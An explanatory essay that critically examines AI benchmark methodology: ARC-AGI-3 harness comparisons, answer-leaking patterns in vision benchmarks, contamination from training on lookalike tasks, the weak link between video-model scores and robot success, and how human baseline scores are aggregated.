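The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. This comparison is unsound because OpenAI's score comes from the public games and Opus 5's comes from the harder semi-private ones. The fair comparison is between the 38.3% and Sol's own 13.3%.

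François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he still ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but he considered general settings fair if they are available to all of a company's customers. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

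ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in both ways, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline score of 99.9% is the best of six with the adapter, but their average is still 98.3%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises the bottom row, where Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no extra reasoning. That is 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100 for the best run in the standard harness.

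In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but it may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, and changing Astra's harness added another 37. The model therefore made the larger difference. Sol's 38.3% on the easier public games also shows that better memory alone was not enough for a near-perfect score.

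Harnesses made for the benchmark can have even larger effects. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99%, but this was on the public games, and the procedure favoured a high score. Opus played every game first, Fable replayed those with scores below 80, and the higher score counted.

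ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should manage with it. The adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. The adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people, because a human player remembers the plan behind the previous move, whereas a model in the standard harness has to reconstruct it from notes.

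### Evidence that models infer the rules

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more actions than people, even once they began to solve the games. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra instead used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Blind trial and error could not solve the levels in so few actions, since random play almost never wins these games. The games were also hidden, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the solutions.

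Astra's notes are more direct evidence. For each game, Astra created a shorthand to record where objects were, how they affected each other and which actions to take next. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", means that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code in a harness called PRO-LONG. In the maze game with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for the patrols' movements. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened. Together, these programs form an explicit world model. But ARC Prize chose these examples because they were interesting, and did not measure how often the programs or notes were correct.

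The comparison with people is also biased, because the score penalises extra actions but not extra thinking. People had about 20 minutes per game and were paid for solving it, not for saving actions, so they had good reason to try a move and see what happened. Astra could reason at length before every move. Its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. The result establishes that Astra needs less experience of a game than people do, but not that it learns with less effort overall. Needing less experience matters where mistakes have serious consequences, as they do for a robot.

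Part of the score may also come from special preparation. Hiding the games prevents a company from training on them, but it can still train on thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize counts this as overfitting and tries to discount it, but cannot inspect how companies train their models. Purpose-built systems can do well on the benchmark. According to Faisal, one from Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of the 2026 competition with 72.56%, and the winning entries could run without an internet connection.

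Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed 97% within about ten weeks of each other. Targeted training or broad progress in handling long tasks could explain this. Results on interactive tests with a very different format would help distinguish the two explanations. If the models had mainly learned the style of ARC-AGI-3, their advantage should shrink on those tests.

### Deterministic grids and real physics

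OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and TNW reports that the company used the score to declare the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

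The organisers can consistently deny that a near-perfect score proves AGI, even though in April they presented their human data as evidence that AGI had not arrived. Failing a test that ordinary people can pass is evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, but a system could pass that test and still lack other skills that general intelligence requires. ARC Prize also warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which counts against any suspicion that it has since changed its standard.

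ARC Prize's own reason for caution is that the games have fixed rules and goals and are *deterministic*, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. This makes learning much easier than it is in the physical world. If pushing a block always moves it one cell, a player can discover the rule with a single push, but if the push works only 80% of the time, the player has to repeat the experiment. Some of AutumnBench's worlds involve this kind of chance.

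Time is also simpler in ARC-AGI-3's games, which wait for the player's next move because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes. A pot on a lit stove keeps heating while a robot decides what to do. The robot also constantly has to judge continuous speeds, forces and amounts of friction, which a player of these games never has to do.

Finally, the grids require almost no perception, because models receive each one as text that gives the exact colour of every cell. GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but still made mistakes on Humanity's First Exam, where misread pictures were the main cause of error. A model could therefore be excellent at working out rules from an exact description and still misjudge a real scene.

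The next version is unlikely to address these limits. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

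## Can a model score well without understanding the physics?

The suspicion that companies trained their models on games resembling those in ARC-AGI-3 applies in some form to every benchmark of physical prediction. A model can score well by using patterns in the questions or by practising on near copies of them. A model that knows the physics can still score poorly if it misreads the picture. Even an accurate measure of prediction may not reliably indicate how well a robot will perform using the model.

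### Questions that need no picture

Models can answer many questions about pictures without seeing them. In a *blind test*, the model receives only the text, and its score is the *blind baseline*. MMMU is a benchmark of college-level problems with images. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images.

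A blind test shows only what a model can already answer. It misses regularities that a model could learn from seeing more of the questions. To find those, Brown and colleagues train a small language model, Qwen2-7B, on the test itself:

1. They divide the questions at random into five groups.
2. They train the model on the text and correct answers of four groups, without images.
3. The model answers the questions in the remaining group.
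4. They repeat this until the model has answered every group.

Statisticians call this procedure *cross-validation*. The model never trains on a question it will have to answer, so it can't simply memorise the answers. If training raises its score by a lot, the questions probably share patterns that give answers away. The scores below combine the probability the model assigned to the correct option with the closeness of its numerical estimates:

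| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about filmed rooms, such as how many chairs there are or how large the room is. More than half of the answers to its counting questions are "2". CV-Bench includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while bookcases are the closer object in none of their 42. The questions in both benchmarks come from templates, which makes such patterns easy to learn. Several VSI-Bench questions can be about the same room, but keeping each room's questions in one group lowered the gain only slightly, to 17.0 points.

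Training on MMMU's other questions barely helped, so GPT-4o's score of 52.3% probably came from general knowledge rather than patterns in the test. A blind test alone would not have revealed the difference between MMStar and VSI-Bench, because before training Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Training then added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

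A developer could exploit these patterns by accident. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, using different rooms, and trained a video model called LLaVA-Video-7B on them. They tested it on the original benchmark and on VSI-Bench-Debiased, a smaller version from which they had removed the questions that were easiest to guess:

| | With video | Blind | Difference |
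|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| Original, after training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Debiased, before training | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Debiased, after training | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

On the original benchmark, the score with video rose by 20.4 points and the blind score rose by 18.8, so the gain with video is weak evidence of a large improvement in spatial understanding. Some of that gain may still have come from better use of the video, but these scores aren't enough to determine how much.

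To make the debiased version, Brown and colleagues wrote filters for each type of question. One filter removed questions about objects whose size was close to the average for their kind. Together the filters removed 54% of the questions. The trained model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap between them grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average, so the increase depends on which questions the filters removed.

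The debiased version still has shortcuts, since training raises the blind score by 11.7 points. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

A more basic objection to removing easily guessed questions is that knowing what is typical is part of knowing about the world. A robot that expects a dishwasher to be the usual size will nearly always be right, but a test made mostly of unusual cases penalises it. Keeping the typical cases and pairing each with an unusual one would avoid this, much as IntPhys 2 pairs possible and impossible videos. A model would then need to know what is typical and also notice when a scene is different.

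VSI-Bench tests models on the layout of rooms rather than on motion, but the same check would suit some tests of physical prediction. In ENACT's inverse task, for example, a model has to order a list of changes to a scene. It might get part of the order right without the pictures, because someone has to open a fridge before putting a tomato in it.

Training on text can't reveal shortcuts in the pictures or in the actions a test allows. *DeepPHY*, which tests vision-language models on six physics games and simulators, found a shortcut of this kind in billiards. GPT-4o mini achieved a 100% success rate by hitting the target ball at full power along the most direct path to a pocket and repeating whatever worked. None of the models planned shots using finer physics, such as putting spin on the cue ball to position it for the next shot.

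In tests that require actions, a program that acts at random can serve as the blind baseline. In one of the games, the player removes blocks at the right moments so that balls fall into a pit. OpenAI's o3 solved 81.7% of these puzzles within ten attempts, but random choices solved 62.5%. Its score on the PHYRE puzzles was much lower, at 23.1%, but random choices solved only 7.6% of those.

### Practice on lookalike tasks

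Keeping the test questions secret is the usual protection against contamination. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the grid puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-3, had secret test sets, and each puzzle was different. Memorising the published puzzles would therefore not have given a model the answers to the secret ones.

The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes a sign that a model already knew the ARC puzzles. During testing, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours. In its reasoning, it still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. Even a model that knew ARC's ten colours, but not their numbers, would have only a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both correctly.

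ARC puzzles were therefore almost certainly in Gemini 3's training data. The published puzzles use the same colours as the secret ones, so this is not evidence that the secret ones leaked. It also doesn't show how much training on ARC puzzles raised the model's score.

ARC Prize suspects a subtler problem. A developer can defeat a secret test set without seeing any of it:

1. A model invents new puzzles in the style of the published ones.
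2. It tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the solutions.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, then starts again.

After a model has trained on millions of puzzles, almost any secret puzzle in the same style will resemble one it has seen. The model then needs to adapt very little, although the test was meant to measure adaptation. A search of the training data for copies of the secret puzzles would find nothing, because the training puzzles are similar but not identical.

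ARC Prize believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. The colour code supports that belief only weakly, since ordinary exposure to the published puzzles would also explain it. But in the VSI-Bench experiment, training on 10,000 lookalikes raised the video model's score by 20.4 points, even though none of them were questions from the test.

Tests built on simulators are especially easy to train for, because a simulator can produce endless new scenes along with the correct outcomes. But training on many simulated collisions might also teach a model how collisions work. Testing the model on a different kind of scene helps show whether it has learned the physics or only prepared for the test. If a model trained on thousands of scenes with rolling balls also does well with sliding boxes, it has probably learned something about motion, but if its score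 falls to the level of guessing, it has probably learned only the pattern of the training scenes.

PHYRE can measure this difference because it includes both familiar and unfamiliar types of puzzle, and ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar private games serve the same purpose. Most of ARC-AGI-3's games are private, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one. This gives developers fewer examples to imitate, but it also makes it harder for outside researchers to check the benchmark's quality.

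### Misread scenes

Low scores can mislead too. Suppose a model predicts that a ball will roll into a gap, but the ball stops short. The model may have underestimated friction, or it may have modelled friction correctly but overestimated the ball's speed from the visual input. A developer would add more examples of friction to fix the first error and improve the model's vision to fix the second.

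The experiment suggested earlier, in which a model receives an exact description of the scene, would measure how much each kind of error lowers the score. If a model scored 40% with pictures and 70% with descriptions of the same scenes, misperception would account for about 30 of the 60 points it lost with pictures. Errors in physics or arithmetic would account for the other 30.

A description can also change the task, though. Exact numbers may turn it into a physics exam question that a model can solve with a textbook formula, and a long list of coordinates may be harder for a language model to use than a picture.

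Many earlier simulated tests gave agents the state of the scene directly, for instance as a table of objects and their properties. *DeepPHY* gives models pictures instead, but adds labels or a grid to most of them to make objects easier to identify and locate. In Cut the Rope, where the player cuts ropes to swing a piece of candy towards a monster, every rope and prop has a number. The models still did poorly. Claude Opus 4 completed 26% of the levels, compared with 41% for people and 11% for random actions.

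The paper attributes most of the failures to wrong timing or order, such as cutting a rope before the candy had gained enough speed. It concludes that the models' problem is reasoning rather than perception, since the labels showed them which objects they could use. This conclusion is too strong, because a number on a rope doesn't show how fast the candy is swinging, so a model could identify every object correctly and still misjudge the speed.

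One of the simulators, Kinetix, offers a more direct comparison. The player controls motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue one while avoiding a red one, and the models attempted these tasks both with and without labels. These are the success rates when models simply chose actions, without first having to predict the result:

| | Easy, no labels | Easy, labels | Medium, no labels | Medium, labels | Hard, no labels | Hard, labels |
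|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 50% | 63% | 36% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 54% | 68% | 24% | 35% | 4% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 53% | 40% | 38% | 11% | 9% |
| Random actions | 30% | 35% | 31% | 40% | 11% | 7% |

The experiment in *DeepPHY* was too small to show whether labels helped, though the paper interprets the full results as evidence that they help on easy tasks and distract models on harder ones. The results include a program that acts at random and can't read labels. With labels, its success rate still rose by 5 points on easy tasks and 9 on medium ones, and fell by 4 on hard ones. These changes must be luck, and many of the changes for the real models are no larger.

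Another approach is to test perception alone. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) collected 2,876 questions about single images, such as how many eggs three trays can hold or which way a fox is looking. Each question had to be clear, have one correct answer, require no specialist knowledge, and be unanswerable from the text alone. Three people also had to answer it correctly on their own. The researchers then removed questions that current models answered easily.

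The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6% of the questions correctly at least once in three attempts. It scored 84% on tracing lines but only 27.5% on counting, though that was the highest counting score of any model. Four leading models said in all three attempts that a fox looking left was looking at the viewer. A model that makes this kind of mistake could easily mispredict where an animal will go next, even if it understands motion well.

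The researchers kept the questions that models found hard, so these scores don't estimate how often models misread everyday scenes. Some questions also take people effort. One asks how many rings are a particular colour, and the answer is 106. Reading text, shapes and charts makes up 71% of the benchmark, so the overall score mostly reflects skills that matter little for predicting motion.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that even their filters don't isolate perception, since a model can also fail by misunderstanding a question or reasoning badly about what it sees. The benchmark's still images also don't show speed or acceleration. Researchers would need to measure both perception and prediction in the same moving scenes to explain why a model fails a physical test.

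### From video scores to robot success

Robotics developers use video models in two main ways. A model can generate examples for training the program that controls a robot, or it can generate a video of a task for other software to translate into movements. In both cases, a good benchmark score should predict the robot's success at the task.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated two-armed robot. It scored videos from 14 models on 16 measures, ranging from sharpness to the accuracy of the robot arm's path, and averaged these into one score. Seventy people also rated 3,500 videos. For six of the models, it also measured success at adjusting a bottle and ringing a bell.

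In *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test*, Fan, Chi and colleagues (2026) combined 22 measures of video quality, physics, planning and instruction following into a benchmark called WoW-World-Eval. They compared its overall score with ratings from 15 experts. They also tested eight models on nine tasks with a real robot. Software called an *inverse dynamics model* calculated the movements needed to produce each video, and the robot carried them out.

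| Benchmark | What the video score was compared with | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldArena | People's ratings | 14 | 0.83 |
| WorldArena | Success after training on generated examples (simulated) | 6 | 0.60 |
| WorldArena | Success when following generated videos (simulated) | 6 | 0.36 |
| WoW-World-Eval | Experts' ratings | 9 | 0.93 |
| WoW-World-Eval | Success when following generated videos (real robot) | 8 | 0.37 |

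Fan and colleagues state that robot success correlates with their benchmark, but the figure of 0.37 was calculated from their published scores. The overall score also correlated at 0.68 with how often 13 people mistook a model's videos for real ones.

WorldArena and WoW-World-Eval both agree well with human judgement, so they are useful for choosing a video generator whose output will satisfy viewers, but this agreement is not evidence that the videos will help a robot. The correlations between benchmark scores and task success are based on too few models to show whether the scores predict success. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.6 to 0.9 for WorldArena's correlation of 0.36, and about −0.5 to 0.9 for WoW-World-Eval's 0.37. Leaving out one model, Hailuo, would raise WoW-World-Eval's correlation, which was measured on a real robot, from 0.37 to 0.66.

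WorldArena's planning results also varied too little to be very informative. On the bell task, five of the six models succeeded between 19% and 21% of the time, so no score could have predicted how those five ranked.

The success rates themselves are better evidence of a gap between how right a video looks and how useful it is. Hailuo had the highest overall score on WoW-World-Eval, but the real robot succeeded only 2.5% of the time when following its videos. In WorldArena, following generated videos worked at best 20% of the time on the bottle task and 35% on the bell task, while a control program trained on real examples succeeded 77% and 66% of the time.

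One likely reason is that viewers accept any believable movement, while a robot needs one that works for its own arm. Google's Veo 3.1 had WorldArena's best score for plausible contact between the robot and objects, at 0.79 out of 1, but only 0.12 for the accuracy of the arm's path. CtrlWorld, a model built for robots, scored 0.62 for contact and 0.48 for path accuracy. Part of the difference comes from the models' inputs, because CtrlWorld receives the robot's actions, whereas Veo has to infer the movement from a description.

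The translation from video to movement can fail too. Fan and colleagues trained their inverse dynamics model only on real recordings, so it may infer the wrong movements from a generated video that looks unusual, even if the motion shown is correct. A version of WoW, which was trained on data from real robots, had the highest success rate on the real robot, at 40.7%. Several people worked on both WoW and the benchmark, so a replication by another team on a different robot would be valuable.

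A revised version of *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates bad predictions from bad control by giving the software that chooses a robot's movements the true future frames instead of generated ones. With the true frames, the software succeeded at adjusting a bottle 66% of the time, compared with 32% without any future frames and 33% with the true frames in the wrong order. The software therefore does use predictions, but it would still fail about a third of the time even if they were perfect. Reporting this 66% ceiling next to each model's result would show how many failures better prediction could prevent.

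### From simulators to real robots

Most robot tests of world models take place in simulators, which are cheaper and safer than real robots. The first version of the same paper, by Shang, Tang and colleagues, *WorldArena 2.0* (May 2026), compared six models on two simulators and a real robot. These are the success rates when the robot followed the models' plans, averaged over two tasks on RoboTwin and two on the real robot:

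| | RoboTwin (simulator) | LIBERO (simulator) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Genie Envisioner | 15% | 6% | 10% |
| TesserAct | 18% | 38% | 15% |
| Vidar | 10.5% | 14% | 20% |
| Wan 2.2 | 16% | 24% | 5% |
| CogVideoX | 12% | 2% | 25% |

CogVideoX did best on the real robot although it was among the weakest in both simulators. Across the six models, results in the two simulators have a correlation of 0.74, but results on the real robot have a correlation of −0.30 with RoboTwin and 0.04 with LIBERO. The paper concludes that simulated performance is not a reliable substitute for tests on real robots.

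The data are too limited to show that simulators are useless. All the success rates on the real robot are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts per task. With so few attempts, a model's result could easily be off by 15 points. The tasks were also different, since the real robot poured water and wiped a table, while RoboTwin's tasks were the bottle and the bell. A model's rank might therefore change because of the new tasks rather than the move from simulation to a real robot. Running the same tasks in both settings would separate these explanations.

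World models look more useful as places for robots to practise. In the same study, a control program that initially rang the bell 44% of the time reached 75% after practising in the best world model, compared with 87% after practising in the simulator. This kind of practice works only if the world model responds sensibly to many different actions, so the result is good evidence that the model had learned some of the simulator's dynamics. However, the final test was in the simulator, not on a real robot.

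World models can also overestimate how often a robot's control program will succeed. WorldArena tested five control programs in two world models, and both gave higher success rates than the simulator did. WorldArena suggests that the models may have overfitted to successful examples. A developer who relied on such a model might deploy a robot before it was ready.

There appears to be no published comparison of scores on IntPhys 2, Physics-IQ or ARC-AGI-3 with success on real robots. A convincing comparison would need more models than WorldArena or WoW-World-Eval used, because even a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 is hard to distinguish from zero with fewer than about 16 models. Each model would also need dozens of attempts at every task.

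## What counts as human performance?

Many of the comparisons above rest on a human score, such as 96.4% on IntPhys 2 or 90.2% on AutumnBench. Each of these figures combines several people's answers by a rule the researchers chose, and neither is the score of a typical person. Another rule would have produced a different figure from the same answers. Human scores also depend on what people saw, how much time they had and how the researchers picked the questions.

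### A vote of three raters

For the human score in *IntPhys 2*, people watched videos of about ten seconds and rated each from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible). Three people rated each video, and the majority view counted as the human answer. These majority answers scored 96.4% on the main set and 92.4% on the held-out set. Nobody rated more than 96 of the 1,416 videos, so at least 45 people took part.

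A vote is usually more accurate than the people voting. If three raters judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that all three raters are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. For p = 0.9, this gives 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, so a majority vote of three raters who are each right 90% of the time is right 97.2% of the time.

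If raters made mistakes independently, each would need to be right about 89% of the time for their vote to be right 96.4% of the time. For the held-out set, they would each need to be right about 83% of the time. Real raters probably did better than this, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult videos, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. If all the raters made exactly the same mistakes, each would score 96.4%. A typical rater's score on the main set is therefore probably between 89% and 96%.

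Before rating, each rater also watched ten videos and learned that the objects in them behaved plausibly. This taught them what normal motion looks like in the simulator, whose oddities might otherwise have seemed impossible. The language models of 2025 could not take in ten videos at once, so they instead received a written explanation that the videos came from a simulator and that they should judge the events rather than the quality of the simulation.

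The models had an advantage too, because each main-set score is the best of several runs. A program that guessed on all 1,012 videos would score 50% on average, but the best of 12 such runs would average about 52.6%. Voting could have raised the human score by more, up to about seven points.

These two effects matter little when the best model of 2025 is almost 40 points behind people. They would matter for a model that scored 93%, which would be below the published human level but possibly above a typical rater. Taking a majority vote over three runs of each model would score people and models by the same rule. It would have helped the 2025 models very little, since a majority vote of three independent answers, each right 56% of the time, is right only 59% of the time.

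### The 80th percentile of 20 attempts

For AutumnBench, Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They screened out colour-blind people and anyone who failed attention or comprehension checks. Each participant attempted five problems of the same type, which gave 20 attempts at each of the 129 problems. The human score on a problem is the 80th percentile of those 20 attempts.

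Masked-frame and planning problems are pass or fail. If six of 20 people solve one, the sorted scores are 14 zeros and six ones. The 80th percentile falls among the ones, so the human score is 100% even though 70% of the people failed. Five correct attempts would be enough to give the same result.

The rule also rewards luck. In the masked-frame task, someone who guesses among the six options is right one time in six. If all 20 people guessed, the chance that at least five would be right is

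1 − Σ C(20, k) (1/6)ᵏ (5/6)²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.23, summed over k = 0 to 4

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 20. A crowd of guessers would therefore earn full credit on about 23% of the problems, though each member would average only 17%. That 23% is similar to what the 2025 models scored on this task with one attempt each.

The effect is larger for people who do better than guessing but are far from perfect. If everyone had a 36% chance of solving each pass-or-fail problem, the rule would produce a human score of about 90%. The participants' real average was probably higher than 36%, because problems vary in difficulty and the rule gives no extra credit when more than five people solve an easy one, but we can't tell how much higher from the published score.

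Warrier and colleagues chose the 80th percentile to represent "the average engaged human", because online participants' results varied widely even after screening, often due to differences in effort rather than ability. Their concern is reasonable, since a plain average would fully count an attempt by someone who clicks through a problem to finish sooner, which is weak evidence of whether people can solve it.

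But the rule excludes failures due to lack of ability as well as those due to lack of effort. If 15 careful people fail a hard problem and five others solve it, the score excludes the 15 failures, just as it would exclude 15 careless attempts. The rule is also applied to each problem separately, so the "human" with 90.2% is a composite of whoever did well on each one. Ranking participants by their average over five problems would at least describe real people. Researchers can also reduce careless attempts by paying participants for success, as ARC Prize did.

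Cost limited the models to one attempt at each problem, so a model with a 30% chance of solving every problem would score 30%. With 20 attempts, scored by the rule used for people, it would score about 76%. The real gain would be smaller because a model fails some problems on every attempt. Still, part of the 50-point gap between people and Claude Opus 4.6 must come from the scoring rule, and measuring that part would require the individual human results.

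The worlds also ran in real time for people, at three to eight frames per second, but advanced only when a model acted. People therefore had less time to think, but by pausing they could see which objects moved without a key press. A model had to choose to wait, and waiting and resetting together made up less than 7% of every model's distinct actions. For people, waiting and resetting each made up about 12.5%. Some of people's apparent skill at exploring may therefore come from the interface. Running the worlds the same way for both would test this.

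### Comparing mistakes as well as accuracy

In Physion, Bear and colleagues tested how well people and models predict whether two marked objects will touch. They scored people individually and also compared people's mistakes with the models'. They recruited 800 people through Prolific, 100 for each of eight types of scene, such as falling dominoes or draped cloth. After ten practice scenes with feedback, each participant watched the first 1.5 seconds of 150 scenes and answered yes or no. The researchers excluded 112 people under an attention rule they had registered in advance.

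Physion participants were right 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is far below the 96.4% on IntPhys 2, mostly because the tasks differ. IntPhys 2 raters saw the whole event, while Physion participants saw only a brief part and had to predict the outcome, and Bear and colleagues deliberately included some scenes that are hard or impossible to predict. The way answers were aggregated also explains some of the difference. A majority vote of three independent people, each right 71% of the time, would score about 80%.

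Two models can both score 71% and fail on completely different scenes. To detect this, Bear and colleagues calculated the correlation, across scenes, between a model's output and the average human response. They also used *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how often a model's answers match one person's, beyond the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected if the answers were unrelated. Suppose a model and a person are each right 71% of the time and each answer "yes" half the time, so that pₑ is 0.5. Their kappa depends on how far their mistakes overlap:

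| Mistakes of the model and the person | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| On different scenes every time | 42% | −0.16 |
| Unrelated | 59% | 0.18 |
| On the same scenes every time | 100% | 1 |

People also disagree with each other, so Bear and colleagues calculated kappa for pairs of people and called the middle 95% of values the "human zone". A model inside the zone on every measure would be statistically indistinguishable from a person. None of the models, all from 2021, fully reached it. Some models that received exact positions and shapes from the simulator matched human accuracy on many types of scene but made different mistakes from people. Models that received only video were much less accurate.

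More accurate models also tended to make more human-like mistakes. Bear and colleagues take this as weak evidence that evolution or experience has tuned human perception for predictions of this kind. But part of the pattern would appear even if the models' mistakes were unrelated to people's, because kappa rises with accuracy. For a person who is right 71% of the time and a model with accuracy a, the expected kappa would then be 0.42 × (2a − 1), which is 0 for a model that guesses and 0.42 for a perfect one. Comparing each model's kappa with this expected value would show whether its mistakes resemble people's more than its accuracy alone explains.

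Bear and colleagues argue that systematic human errors probably reflect useful simplifications, because people ignore details that rarely matter in everyday life. A world model that makes the same errors may have learned the same simplifications. Researchers could test whether sharing human errors helps by comparing models of equal accuracy to see if the ones with more human-like errors cope better with unfamiliar scenes.

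Human errors can also help expose shortcuts that models use. If the first 1.5 seconds of a scene contain too little information to predict the outcome, people will do badly on it. A model that gets many such scenes right must be using some clue other than the physics.

However, a robot's prediction is right only if it matches what happens. If most people wrongly expect a stack of plates to stand, a robot that shares their expectation will break the plates. Bear and colleagues suggest that adding noise to the models with exact inputs might make their predictions more like people's. The noise may also make the predictions less accurate, which a psychologist studying human judgement could accept but a robot's developer would have no reason to. A robot that works with people needs to anticipate their mistakes, such as reaching for a ball in the wrong place, but it can do this without making the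 same mistakes itself. Human-like errors are therefore more useful for diagnosing a model than as a goal for training one.

### Questions on which people agree

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the widest recent gaps between people and models. The data company Scale AI and the AI company Elorian built the benchmark, which has 522 questions about images and videos where the scene implies the answer without showing it. One question is whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. About a third of the questions are physical and spatial, and the rest cover causes and timing, social situations, and abstract patterns. Models answer in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 marks an answer correct only if it meets every point on a checklist.

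Twenty people scored 93.1%, while the best of the 25 models in the paper, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. On the physical and spatial questions, people scored 94.9% and Astra also scored 53.6%. Gemini 4 Argon has since taken first place on Scale AI's leaderboard with 55.4%, but each score there has a margin of error of about four points.

The human score appears to come from one answer per question, since 93.1% is 486 out of 522. The models' scores are averages over three attempts. Both therefore measure a typical single attempt, which makes this comparison fairer than the ones in IntPhys 2 and AutumnBench. However, the human sample is small. If 20 people shared the questions equally, each answered about 26, and a few unusually careful people could have raised the average noticeably.

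Participants also recorded how confident they were. They were right on 94.1% of the 459 answers they were sure of and 85.7% of the 63 they were unsure of.

The question selection favours people. Every question went through three rounds of review, and reviewers could reject it if people might disagree about the answer. Only 15% of the 3,466 proposed questions passed. Suppose 95% of people agree with the proposed answer to each of 500 questions, and 60% agree with the answer to each of another 500. The average human score is then 77.5%. If three independent reviewers must all agree with an answer, about 429 of the clear questions and 108 of the disputed ones remain, and the average human score rises to 88% even though nobody's reasoning has improved.

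A benchmark needs clear answers, so it needs some filter of this kind. But the resulting 93.1% is people's score on questions that people agree about, not a measure of their visual reasoning in general. The review rounds did not select questions that models fail, so this filter does not explain the models' low scores.

People also decided which answers were correct. In Physion, the simulator records whether two objects touch, but a photograph has no such record. One question asks whether two more books would fit in front of the divider on a library shelf. According to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), three leading models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash) tried the question three times each and said no every time. The answer key lists yes, on the grounds that someone could make room by pushing the other books upright. A reader could reasonably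 defend either answer.

When several models repeatedly give the same "wrong" answer, they may share a weakness, or the answer key may be wrong. Guo and colleagues found that on questions that at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Human answers can help show which explanation is right, but one answer per question is too few. If ten people answered the question about the shelf and six said no, the key would need rechecking.

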